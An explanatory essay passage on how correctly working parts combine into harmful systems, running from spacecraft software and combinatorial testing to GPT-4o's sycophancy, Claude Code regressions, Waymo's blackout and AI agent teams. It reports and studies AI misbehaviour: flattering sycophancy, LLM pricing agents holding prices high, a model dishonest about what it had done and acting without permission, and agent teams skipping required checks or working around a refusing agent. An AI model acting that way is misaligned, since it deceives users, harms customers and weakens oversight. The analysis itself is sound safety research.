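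Correcting one component on its own is riskier. In another of their examples, the jobs advertiser notices that it reaches too few women because household advertisers are outbidding it for new mothers. Raising its bids for all women balances the overall numbers of men and women it reaches, but the additional advertisements go to women without children, and mothers still miss out. The jobs advertiser may not be allowed to collect data on who is a parent.

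The theorems prove that unfair combinations exist for any non-trivial scale, not that most combinations are unfair. Dwork and Ilvento expect the problem to be common in practice, and they cite a study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which advertising intended to be gender-neutral reached people unevenly because other advertisers were competing for the same audience. They advise people who check such systems not to call a whole system fair or unfair based on tests of its separate components, since components that look unfair alone can also add up to a fair system. Some security properties, such as keeping a secret, are equally hard to infer from the parts.

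### Errors in spacecraft software

Logic and invented numbers can show that such failures are possible, but not that they matter much in practice. The best-known evidence comes from Robyn Lutz of JPL, who examined the software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. According to *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a blog summary of her 1993 paper of the same name, 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning that they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz traced errors from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, then to the weakness in the development process that made the mistake likely.

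In about half of the safety-related errors (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), the software performed a required function incorrectly. The rest included missing operations, often a check that incoming data were reasonable, as well as wrong limits and faulty interactions with other components. Apart from interface faults, the main cause of errors was that developers had misunderstood or failed to recognise a requirement, and in nearly half of those cases the requirement was missing altogether. The great majority of interface faults came from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers, rather than within a team.

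All these errors survived earlier checks and were still present when engineers put the parts together. But the sample leaves out errors caught earlier, so it cannot show how much component testing achieves. Most of the errors are also not clear examples of interaction failure, because software that performs a required function incorrectly is malfunctioning if the requirement was in its own specification. Lutz's results are good evidence that misunderstandings about requirements and neighbouring parts last until late in a project, but weaker evidence about how often working parts combine badly.

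Later work at NASA supports this. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski's study of eight spacecraft projects, found that engineers kept discovering requirements during testing and even after launch. Engineers writing for NASA (2013) collected 130 root causes of problems and traced most of them to a poor understanding of what a function or interface had to do, rather than to coding errors. They noted that software, once a subsystem with few interfaces, now connects to or controls virtually every part of a spacecraft.

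A NASA bulletin (2023) covers 55 serious aerospace software incidents and attributes 40% of the errors to missing code. The specification may have required some of that code, in which case an ordinary test should have revealed that it was missing. Where nobody had thought of the situation, there was no code to test and no expected result to check.

These findings all come from aerospace, and people sorted the causes by hand afterward, when a missing requirement is much easier to see. Still, in all of them, many serious errors began with something people failed to write down or tell one another.

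### The case for testing parts anyway

Component tests are still useful. They are cheap, and when one fails, the engineer knows where to look. O'Reilly's *Phase 2*, which describes a survey of design and coding faults, reports that finding faults before system integration costs significantly less than finding them in laboratory tests afterwards. Testing components separately also takes far fewer tests. Ten components with ten relevant states each need 100 tests if engineers take them one at a time, but ten billion if they test every combination of states.

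Component tests also have to come first. The first premise of the assume-guarantee rule is a claim about one part, and without it there is nothing to combine. If the thermostat in the heated room might be broken, we can infer little about the window from a high energy bill. Likewise, an investigator can identify an interaction failure only after establishing that the parts worked.

A good component test can expose an interaction when the testers know what the neighbouring part does. If the testers of the Mars Polar Lander software had simulated a touchdown signal that stopped after 20 milliseconds, as well as one that never stopped, they could have found the error. To do so, they would have needed to know about the brief signal and to take the expected result from the requirements for the whole lander. Lutz similarly recommended that specifications include "defensive" requirements, such as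 checks on incoming data and rules for behaviour under unexpected conditions.

Advocates of formal contracts would go further and have engineers write each part's assumptions in a form that a computer can check. In AGREE, a component's contract must follow from the contracts of its subcomponents, so engineers can check a large design one layer at a time, before anyone has built the parts. A mismatch such as *W* < *H* then shows up as a failed proof. Writing the assumptions also forces one team to ask another what its part does, which addresses the communication problem that Lutz found behind interface faults.

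This argument is strong where engineers know which quantities connect the parts, but weaker where nobody thought to model the connection, as with the robot vacuum that passed a motion sensor and unlocked the front door. A proof covers only the written contracts, and those can be wrong about the world. Lutz recommended formal specifications in addition to ordinary written ones, and her paper cites Leveson's 1991 list of assumptions that often prove false in control software. One is that the specification is correct. Another is that designers can realistically predict the conditions in which the software will run, including transients, which are brief disturbances in a signal. The false touchdown signal on Mars Polar Lander was a transient.

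## Is it enough to test the assembled system?

If tests of the parts cannot show that the whole is safe, the obvious remedy is an *end-to-end test*, which checks the assembled system from input to final result. In the heated room, running both devices for one cold evening would reveal the problem, provided the tester watched the heater and the window as well as the thermometer.

Most products have many more parts than that, and testers can try only a small share of the situations that users will create.

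### Twenty features

Suppose a product has 20 features that can each be on or off. There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of features, and each pair has four settings, which makes 760 pair settings. The whole product has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 configurations. Testing them all at one minute each would take about two years, and a 21st feature would double that.

In *combinatorial testing*, also called *t*-way testing, engineers test every combination of settings for any *t* features instead of every configuration. For 20 on/off features and *t* = 2, eight tests cover all 760 pair settings. In the first test, every feature is off. In the other seven, each feature is on in exactly four tests, and no two features have the same four. Any two groups of four out of seven overlap, so every two features are on together at least once. Because the groups differ, each feature is also on at least once while the other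 is off. There are 35 possible groups of four, so each of the 20 features can have a different one.

Engineers call such a set of tests a *covering array*. Larger values of *t* need more tests, but still far fewer than there are configurations. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial software testing* gives an array of 13 tests that covers every combination of settings for any three of ten on-off features. Testing every configuration of the ten features would take 1,024 tests.

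This only helps if failures need few conditions to coincide. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, two conditions must coincide. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large data system at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and compared them with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. Most failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. Testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws in the 109 medical device recalls with detailed enough records.

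Testing all pairs of input values worked less well in another study they cite, of planning software for the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Those tests found over 80% of the errors in two categories but only about half of the engine and interface bugs. Of these, interface bugs are the most like failures in which no component malfunctioned, so the result is a reason to test combinations of more than two values.

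Error reports may also make failures look simpler than they are. A failure that requires ten conditions to coincide seldom happens and would be hard to diagnose, so the records would contain few such failures even if the software had many faults that could cause them. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn worked, partly addresses this problem. It describes several studies in which testing all combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing found. But exhaustive testing is possible only when there are few enough combinations to try, and NIST acknowledges that its method cannot guarantee finding every defect.

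In this literature, an "interaction" is a combination of conditions that triggers a fault, usually an ordinary bug. The figures therefore don't measure how many conditions an interaction failure needs, though the accidents described earlier suggest that very few can be enough. On Mars Polar Lander, one brief touchdown signal was enough. The Amazon outage needed one slow Enactor and one fast one, but events had to happen in a particular order. Kuhn and colleagues caution that their approach may be less effective for software that depends on sequences of events.

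A covering array also contains only the factors and settings on the tester's list. The Mars Polar Lander testers listed a stuck sensor but not a brief false signal, so no combination of the listed settings would have exposed the error.

Researchers now apply the method to AI models, where the list of factors matters just as much. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that combinatorial testing assumes that most failures come from a few interacting factors. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, explains that the guarantee depends on how testers divide the situation into factors. Suppose testers can alter the picture in four ways, each at three strengths, and can do the same with the question. If they treat the 12 altered pictures as one factor and the 12 altered questions as another, covering all pairs takes 144 tests. If they treat the kind and strength of each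 alteration as separate factors, 16 tests can cover all pairs. Either way, they could truthfully report complete two-way coverage.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Some failures depend on chance, or on circumstances too varied to list. Testers check for these by running the system many times under realistic conditions and counting the failures. If they see none, the failure rate is probably low, but the number of runs limits how low they can show it to be.

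If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So *n* clean runs rule out failure rates above roughly 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons for *n* above 30. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a particular complication can conclude only that the risk is probably below 1%.

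By the same rule, testers need about three million runs without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in a million runs. If one run fails, they need about 4.7 million runs in total.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that language model evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. A model that answers a thousand test queries without a failure could still fail on 0.3% of queries, which would be three million failures per billion.

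The requirement becomes impractical to meet where safety standards are very strict. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software whose permitted probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, testers running one copy would expect to wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would expect to wait 114 years. Repairing each bug and extrapolating from the improvement does not shorten the testing enough. For six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the standard would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

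AI developers can gather test results more quickly, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. A large company can afford three million short conversations. But a person or program has to judge every answer, and Butler and Finelli observe that checking a result can take much longer than producing it.

Jones and colleagues got more from a small sample of test queries by estimating the probability that the model would misbehave on each one, instead of recording whether it misbehaved once. This probability is often above zero even for a query that the model almost always handles well. The highest probabilities in a sample tend to rise in a regular way as the sample grows, so the researchers could extrapolate to larger samples. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of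 the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

That is useful, but it depends on two conditions, as does the 3/*n* rule. The test queries must come from the same source as the real ones. Three million clean runs in fresh sessions, for example, give no information about sessions that users leave open over lunch. The tester must also say in advance which behaviour counts as a failure. In the two cases below, AI companies tested the combined product and approved it, but at least one of these conditions was not met.

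### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with users too readily. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

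At this stage of training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's practice was to test such changes separately, merge them, and then evaluate the merged model. Each change had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

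An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 10 and a flattering one 8, and two new reward signals each add 1.5 points to the flattering answer. With either signal alone, the flattering answer scores 9.5, which is still below 10, but with both it scores 11. A developer who tests the signals one at a time will see the frank answer score higher both times. The effects of the real changes may not have simply added together, and OpenAI wrote only that each may have played a part.

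OpenAI then tested the merged model in several ways. Results were generally good on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of the experts who chat with each model before release said this one's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI decided the positive results outweighed their unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

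The A/B test was realistic, with real users and the complete product, but one of the things it measured was whether people liked the answers. People often like being agreed with, so a more sycophantic model can do better on such a test. Adding more users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model.

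Whether a component malfunctioned depends on whether the component is the finished model or each training change. The finished model violated its specification, because OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. As far as OpenAI's separate tests could show, each training change did what its developers wanted, and the harm came from combining them. So an interaction failure among the changes probably produced the malfunctioning model.

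Unlike the owner of the heated room, OpenAI had the missing requirement in writing but had no test for it. After the rollback, the company began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even if the only evidence is its testers' judgement.

The expert testers did notice something when they examined the assembled model without a fixed list of questions, and their impressions were better evidence than the scores.

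### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, a product in which the language model Claude reads and edits code through tools. In March and April 2026, many users complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes, none of them to the model itself:

| Change | In effect | Purpose | What went wrong | Kind of problem |
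|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the product less intelligent | Deliberate trade-off |
| Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper return to old sessions | The program cleared it at every later turn, not just once | Malfunction |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Shorter answers | Coding quality fell in combination with other prompt changes | Interaction |

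The first change was a mistaken tradeoff, not a malfunction or an interaction failure. In Anthropic's tests, medium reasoning effort had given slightly less intelligent results, with much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic accepted this, but users preferred to wait. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) counts this change among the problems that internal testing failed to catch. That is not quite right, because the tests did detect the loss of quality, and Anthropic underestimated how much users would mind.

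The second change contained an actual bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit remain available to it. Once a session had been idle for an hour, the bug discarded all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn after that. Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its actions, and became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also explains why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

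This bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other, a change in how Claude Code displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested public builds. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

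Anthropic says the bug arose where Claude Code's handling of the conversation, the programming interface to the model, and the model's extended reasoning interact. It was a malfunction, but hard to find for the same reasons as an interaction failure. Few conditions had to coincide, so a covering array might well have exposed it, but only if the testers had included "idle for more than an hour" as a factor, continued the session for several turns, and checked that the reasoning was still there.

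The third change is the best candidate for an interaction failure. Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting it to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, a technique called *ablation*. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6.

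Such a drop is easy to miss. Suppose a model completes 70% of the tasks in an evaluation, and a change reduces this to 67%. If testers try each version on 500 different tasks, the difference in scores has a standard error of about three percentage points, as large as the drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, they would need roughly 3,800 tasks per version. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed, but a team that tests every small edit to a prompt will still be tempted to use far fewer.

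Anthropic's account leaves some doubt about how much of the failure was due to the combination. Removing one line shows what that line does when all the others are present. To show that the others contributed, engineers would also have to measure the line's effect without them, and Anthropic reports no such comparison. If the line does as much damage by itself, it was simply a bad instruction, though still not a malfunction, because the model followed the prompt.

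The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints seemed to describe a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March, but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems. Users had better evidence, including an independent analysis by Stella Laurenzo, described by InfoQ, of 6,852 session files with over 234,000 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from investigating code before changing it to editing straight away. Anthropic's explanation does not confirm everything she reported, but it is consistent with the symptoms she found.

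Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version, to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt, and to release risky changes gradually.

### What testers measure and reproduce

End-to-end tests also miss ordinary malfunctions. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company's evaluations did not capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. One bug at first sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour.

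Another of the bugs had been present for some time in code that helps to choose the next word. An older workaround for a different problem happened to hide it. When engineers fixed that problem properly, they removed the workaround, and the bug began to affect users. Until then, the assembled system had been passing its tests partly because the workaround hid the bug.

A test of the assembled system finds only problems that someone thought to measure, under conditions that someone thought to reproduce. OpenAI did not measure sycophancy before the GPT-4o release. Anthropic did not test the customer version of Claude Code by resuming a session that had been idle for an hour. The evaluations of the word limits probably did not measure what the limits made worse, since the drop appeared only when engineers ran a broader set of evaluations.

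It is hard to think of everything worth measuring. OpenAI trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality if users chose it, and unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about goblins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. The habit also spread to conversations without the Nerdy setting, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as training material. No evaluation score fell, and OpenAI found the pattern because users and employees remarked on it. This habit was mostly harmless, but a reward for one setting could spread a more dangerous habit in the same way.

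Companies have responded by monitoring their products more closely in use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that pre-release evaluations had missed, and that OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and safeguards. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used AI models to search real conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. This method can find problems that nobody listed in advance, but it would probably be worse at finding sycophancy, because sycophancy tends to please people.

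Tests before release can work when they cover the right behaviour and the company is willing to act on them. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become worse in two areas: it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes continued with a task without asking the user's permission. The decline in honesty helped to stop the release, whereas at the time of the GPT-4o update, seventeen months earlier, OpenAI had used its evaluations of deception mainly to track progress.

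Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, which could assemble their own products before releasing them, the investment firm that sold its contracts on 6 May 2010 could not have assembled the stock market for a test, because the other traders' programs belonged to other companies.

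## How do AI systems that each work as intended cause harm together?

AI systems now share roads, markets and office work with other AI systems, and their makers often cannot test the combination beforehand. These systems can cause harm together when many copies of one system need the same help at once, when systems adapt to one another, when they make the same mistakes, or when agents in a team divide a task badly. The San Francisco case below happened in real traffic, but most of the evidence about pricing and agent teams comes from simulations.

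### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote operator a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog. According to Waymo's filing to California's Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), the first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the requests rose far above their usual volume, answers took longer, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

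Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The count includes some stops caused by ordinary traffic rather than dark signals. After more than 96% of the stops, the car resumed driving by itself.

An example with invented numbers shows why fleet size matters. Suppose the operators can answer 20 requests a minute, and during a power cut each moving car sends one request every 20 minutes. A fleet of 200 cars sends 10 requests a minute and gets quick answers. A fleet of 800 sends 40 a minute, twice what the operators can answer, so a queue forms. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once 400 cars are waiting and 400 are driving. By then an answer takes 20 minutes, although every car and operator is working as before. A test with one car, or with 200, would not reveal the problem.

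Waymo's explanation fits this pattern. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts. By March 2026, it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

The consequences went beyond traffic jams. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Waymo knows of two cases in which first responders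 had to move its cars, while the city counts at least four in which they moved driverless cars.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once, and thought Waymo should have suspended the service earlier. If Waymo's procedures required staff to suspend the service at a certain backlog, the delay was a malfunction. If there was no such rule, the incident is a good example of an interaction failure, because the cars were designed to wait for an answer on the assumption that one would come soon, which was true only while few cars needed help.

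Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. Both changes use information that no single car had. Some of the stranded cars were also blocking one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet and society at Stanford's law school, points out that freeing one car may require moving another first, which is hard if remote assistance treats each car separately.

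### Pricing programs that keep prices high

Unlike Waymo's cars, which competed for the same operators, pricing programs learn from one another, because each one's best price depends on what its rivals charge. Economists have long worried that such programs could reach high prices without anyone agreeing to fix them.

Calvano and colleagues demonstrated this in a 2020 simulation using Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and learns which ones bring the most reward in the long run. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) recounts that the programs learned to punish a rival's price cut with low prices of their own, then to ease the punishment over several rounds. Sceptics doubted that companies would use such programs, because the programs needed long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit them.

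Language models need no such training, so Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4. Two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. In each of 300 rounds, an agent for each firm sees recent prices and its own sales and profits, then sets a price. Its instructions are to maximise the firm's long-run profit. They do not suggest cooperating with the other firm, and the agents cannot message each other.

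The experiment's demand formula gives the following profits per round:

| Price of firm A | Price of firm B | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| 1.60 | 1.92 | 40.5 | 17.3 |
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

A single owner of both firms would charge 1.92. The competitive price is 1.47, at which neither firm could earn more in that round by changing its price alone. If both charge 1.92 and A cuts its price to 1.60, A earns nearly 7 more in that round. But if B responds and both end up at 1.47, A earns 11.5 less in every later round than when both charged 1.92. An agent that expects B to respond therefore has good reason to keep its price high.

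Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both, but one set led to substantially higher prices, with profits close to the maximum. That set repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. To find the cause of the high prices, the researchers stopped runs partway, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and continued. The agents then set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause. The result also held with a different model. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 agents charged 1.79 on average over the last 50 rounds.

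The researchers had also tested a GPT-4 agent as the only seller in a market. In all three runs it found a nearly optimal price within 100 rounds, and it earned 99% of the possible profit in 96% of the remaining rounds. A company that tested the agent this way would correctly conclude that it does its job. The agent also does its job with a rival present, but this harms the customers, who do not appear in either agent's instructions.

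Later experiments show that the outcome depends on details that are easy to overlook. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated two sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper one gets all the customers. This usually drives prices down to near cost, and 25 of 28 pairings of conventional learning programs had ended there after ten million rounds. Language-model agents kept prices high if they set a new price every round and saw the full record of their rival's prices. Prices fell when both agents instead worked from summaries and only occasionally updated a set of probabilities for different prices. When agents of both designs met, one could hold its price high while the other regularly undercut it, and both still charged well above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examines only the prompts and the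 underlying models will miss part of what determines prices.

High prices are not inevitable, even in simulations. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that differences between the agents mostly bring prices down, although a larger model can set a high price that a smaller one then follows. An explicit instruction not to collude brought prices down almost to cost. But prices barely changed when Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which in theory should make price cuts more attractive.

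Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and others, in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than other firms. This could happen if the programs were keeping each other's prices high, but also if each program simply found a better price for its own firm, or if firms with growing markups were more likely to buy such programs.

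### Screening models that reject the same people

AI systems can also cause harm together without responding to one another. Suppose five employers each screen job applicants with their own model, and each model wrongly rejects 20% of qualified people. Out of 10,000 qualified applicants, how many do all five employers reject?

| How the models' mistakes are related | Applicants rejected by all five |
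|---|---|
| Independent | about 3 |
| Half of each model's mistakes are the same in all five | about 1,000 |
| All the same | 2,000 |

As with the two hiring filters described earlier, an examiner who checks the models one at a time cannot tell the rows apart. Someone misjudged by one model can apply elsewhere, but that does not help if every model misjudges them. In the middle row, applying to five more employers with similar models would help almost none of the 1,000.

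Toups, Bommasani and colleagues looked for this pattern in 2023 in deployed models that classify text, images and speech. Across 11 datasets, they found cases that every available model got wrong. When individual models improved, the number of such cases rarely fell, because the improvements were mostly on cases that another model already got right. The study tested the models on datasets, so it does not show how many people have lost jobs or loans this way.

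A similar problem can occur inside one organisation when agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, calls this *monoculture collapse*. A company that has one agent check another's work may therefore get less protection than it expects if both agents run on the same model.

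The harm from the five screening models depends on all five, yet each model can meet its specification if that specification tolerates a 20% error rate. This is not strictly an interaction failure, because the models do not act on one another. Comparing results person by person, the remedy for the two filters, is harder when the models belong to competing employers.

### Teams of language-model agents

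In a team of agents, each agent's output becomes another's input. Besides monoculture collapse, Reid and colleagues describe five ways in which such teams fail. Some of these begin with an ordinary mistake by one agent, and others need no mistake at all:

| Failure mode | What happens | Does it require a malfunction? |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent's mistake spreads through the others' work | Usually |
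| Inter-agent communication failures | Agents misread messages, lose information or go round in circles | Not always, since a message can be correct but ambiguous |
| Monoculture collapse | Similar agents fail on the same inputs | Usually, in several agents at once |
| Conformity bias | Agents confirm one another's errors when they should be checking them | Usually |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows, wants or will do | No |
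| Mixed motive dynamics | Each agent pursues its own goal sensibly, but the joint result is poor | No |

The last column is not part of the guide. The guide also doesn't estimate how common each failure is, which depends heavily on the team.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, did count failures. They collected records of seven multi-agent systems working on more than 200 tasks, such as writing software and solving mathematics problems. The records averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Six experts read them, and three of these experts revised the definitions of the failures until they could apply them consistently. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their score rose from 0.24 to 0.88. The resulting classification, called MAST, has 14 failure modes in three categories:

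| Category | Share of failures | Errors one agent can make by itself | Errors that involve another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.77% | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying its role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop | None |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 36.94% | Restarting the conversation; drifting off the task; acting against its own reasoning | Not asking for clarification; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input |
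| Task verification | 21.30% | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly | None |

The split between the last two columns is not part of MAST. Eleven of the 14 modes are errors that a single agent can make, so they are not interaction failures. For example, an agent that disobeys its task specification is malfunctioning. The other three modes are all in the middle category, so they account for at most 37% of the failures. Even these can be malfunctions if the agent had instructions to share what it knew.

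Cemri and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. They think many of the failures come from how the team is organised, and they doubt that better models alone will solve the problem. They tried to improve the agents' roles and organisation, which helped somewhat but left many failures. But the systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, and today's models are much less likely to lose track of a task. The study also cannot show what the same agents would have done alone. That requires comparing agents working alone and together, as several researchers did in simulations in 2026.

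*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) reports the most tightly controlled comparison. In each task, an agent chooses whether to carry out an operation directly, first check a condition such as a required approval, or do nothing. Three other agents prepare advice for it. Zhu saved their final message, then gave the deciding agent that message, a neutral one in the same format, or none, and kept everything else the same. The experiment used four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.

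When the agent already had what it needed to act safely, it broke the rules in 1.0% of cases with no message, 5.0% with the neutral message and 21.4% with the real message. In other tasks, only the other agents knew how to carry out the check, and the real message raised the share of tasks completed safely by 74 percentage points compared with no message. So cutting off communication would not make such teams safe in general.

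The violation rate depended heavily on whether the message recommended doing the check or going ahead without it. The advising agents therefore arguably malfunctioned when they recommended skipping a required check. But a tester who examined only the deciding agent, without any messages, would have measured a violation rate of 1% and badly underestimated the risk. Zhu designed the tasks to bring out these effects, and each involved a single decision, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real teams break rules.

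*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied longer tasks. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave the same 12 assignments to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. Ten were business consulting projects based on actions US federal agencies had taken against companies, and two were software projects. In all of them, business goals conflicted with ethics. In one, a regional bank wanted higher profits and could get them through discriminatory lending.

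With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Another language model graded the consulting proposals from 1 to 7 against principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. On a project to expand a social media service, single agents averaged 6.53 and teams 3.41. Single agents refused assignments more often, and refusals counted as perfectly ethical, but this explained only about a fifth of the overall gap. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found the gap, although their scores agreed only moderately with the model's.

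The records of the teams' work suggest two reasons. Agents with narrow subtasks, such as analysing costs, overlooked ethical limits on the whole project. And when an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. The refusing agent did what its developers intended, but its refusal no longer stopped the work. Having agents review the work did not eliminate the gap.

Shen and colleagues claim only that such cases exist in realistic settings, not that every model behaves this way. It is also debatable whether any component malfunctioned. An agent that helps write a discriminatory lending plan violates the constitution regardless of what the other agents do. But an agent that accurately works out which loans are most profitable may not violate it, and the harm then comes from how the other agents use its answer.

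A team of AI agents can be less effective than a single agent. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks from real open-source projects. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible but often required changes to the same code. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the success rate of a single agent that built both features.

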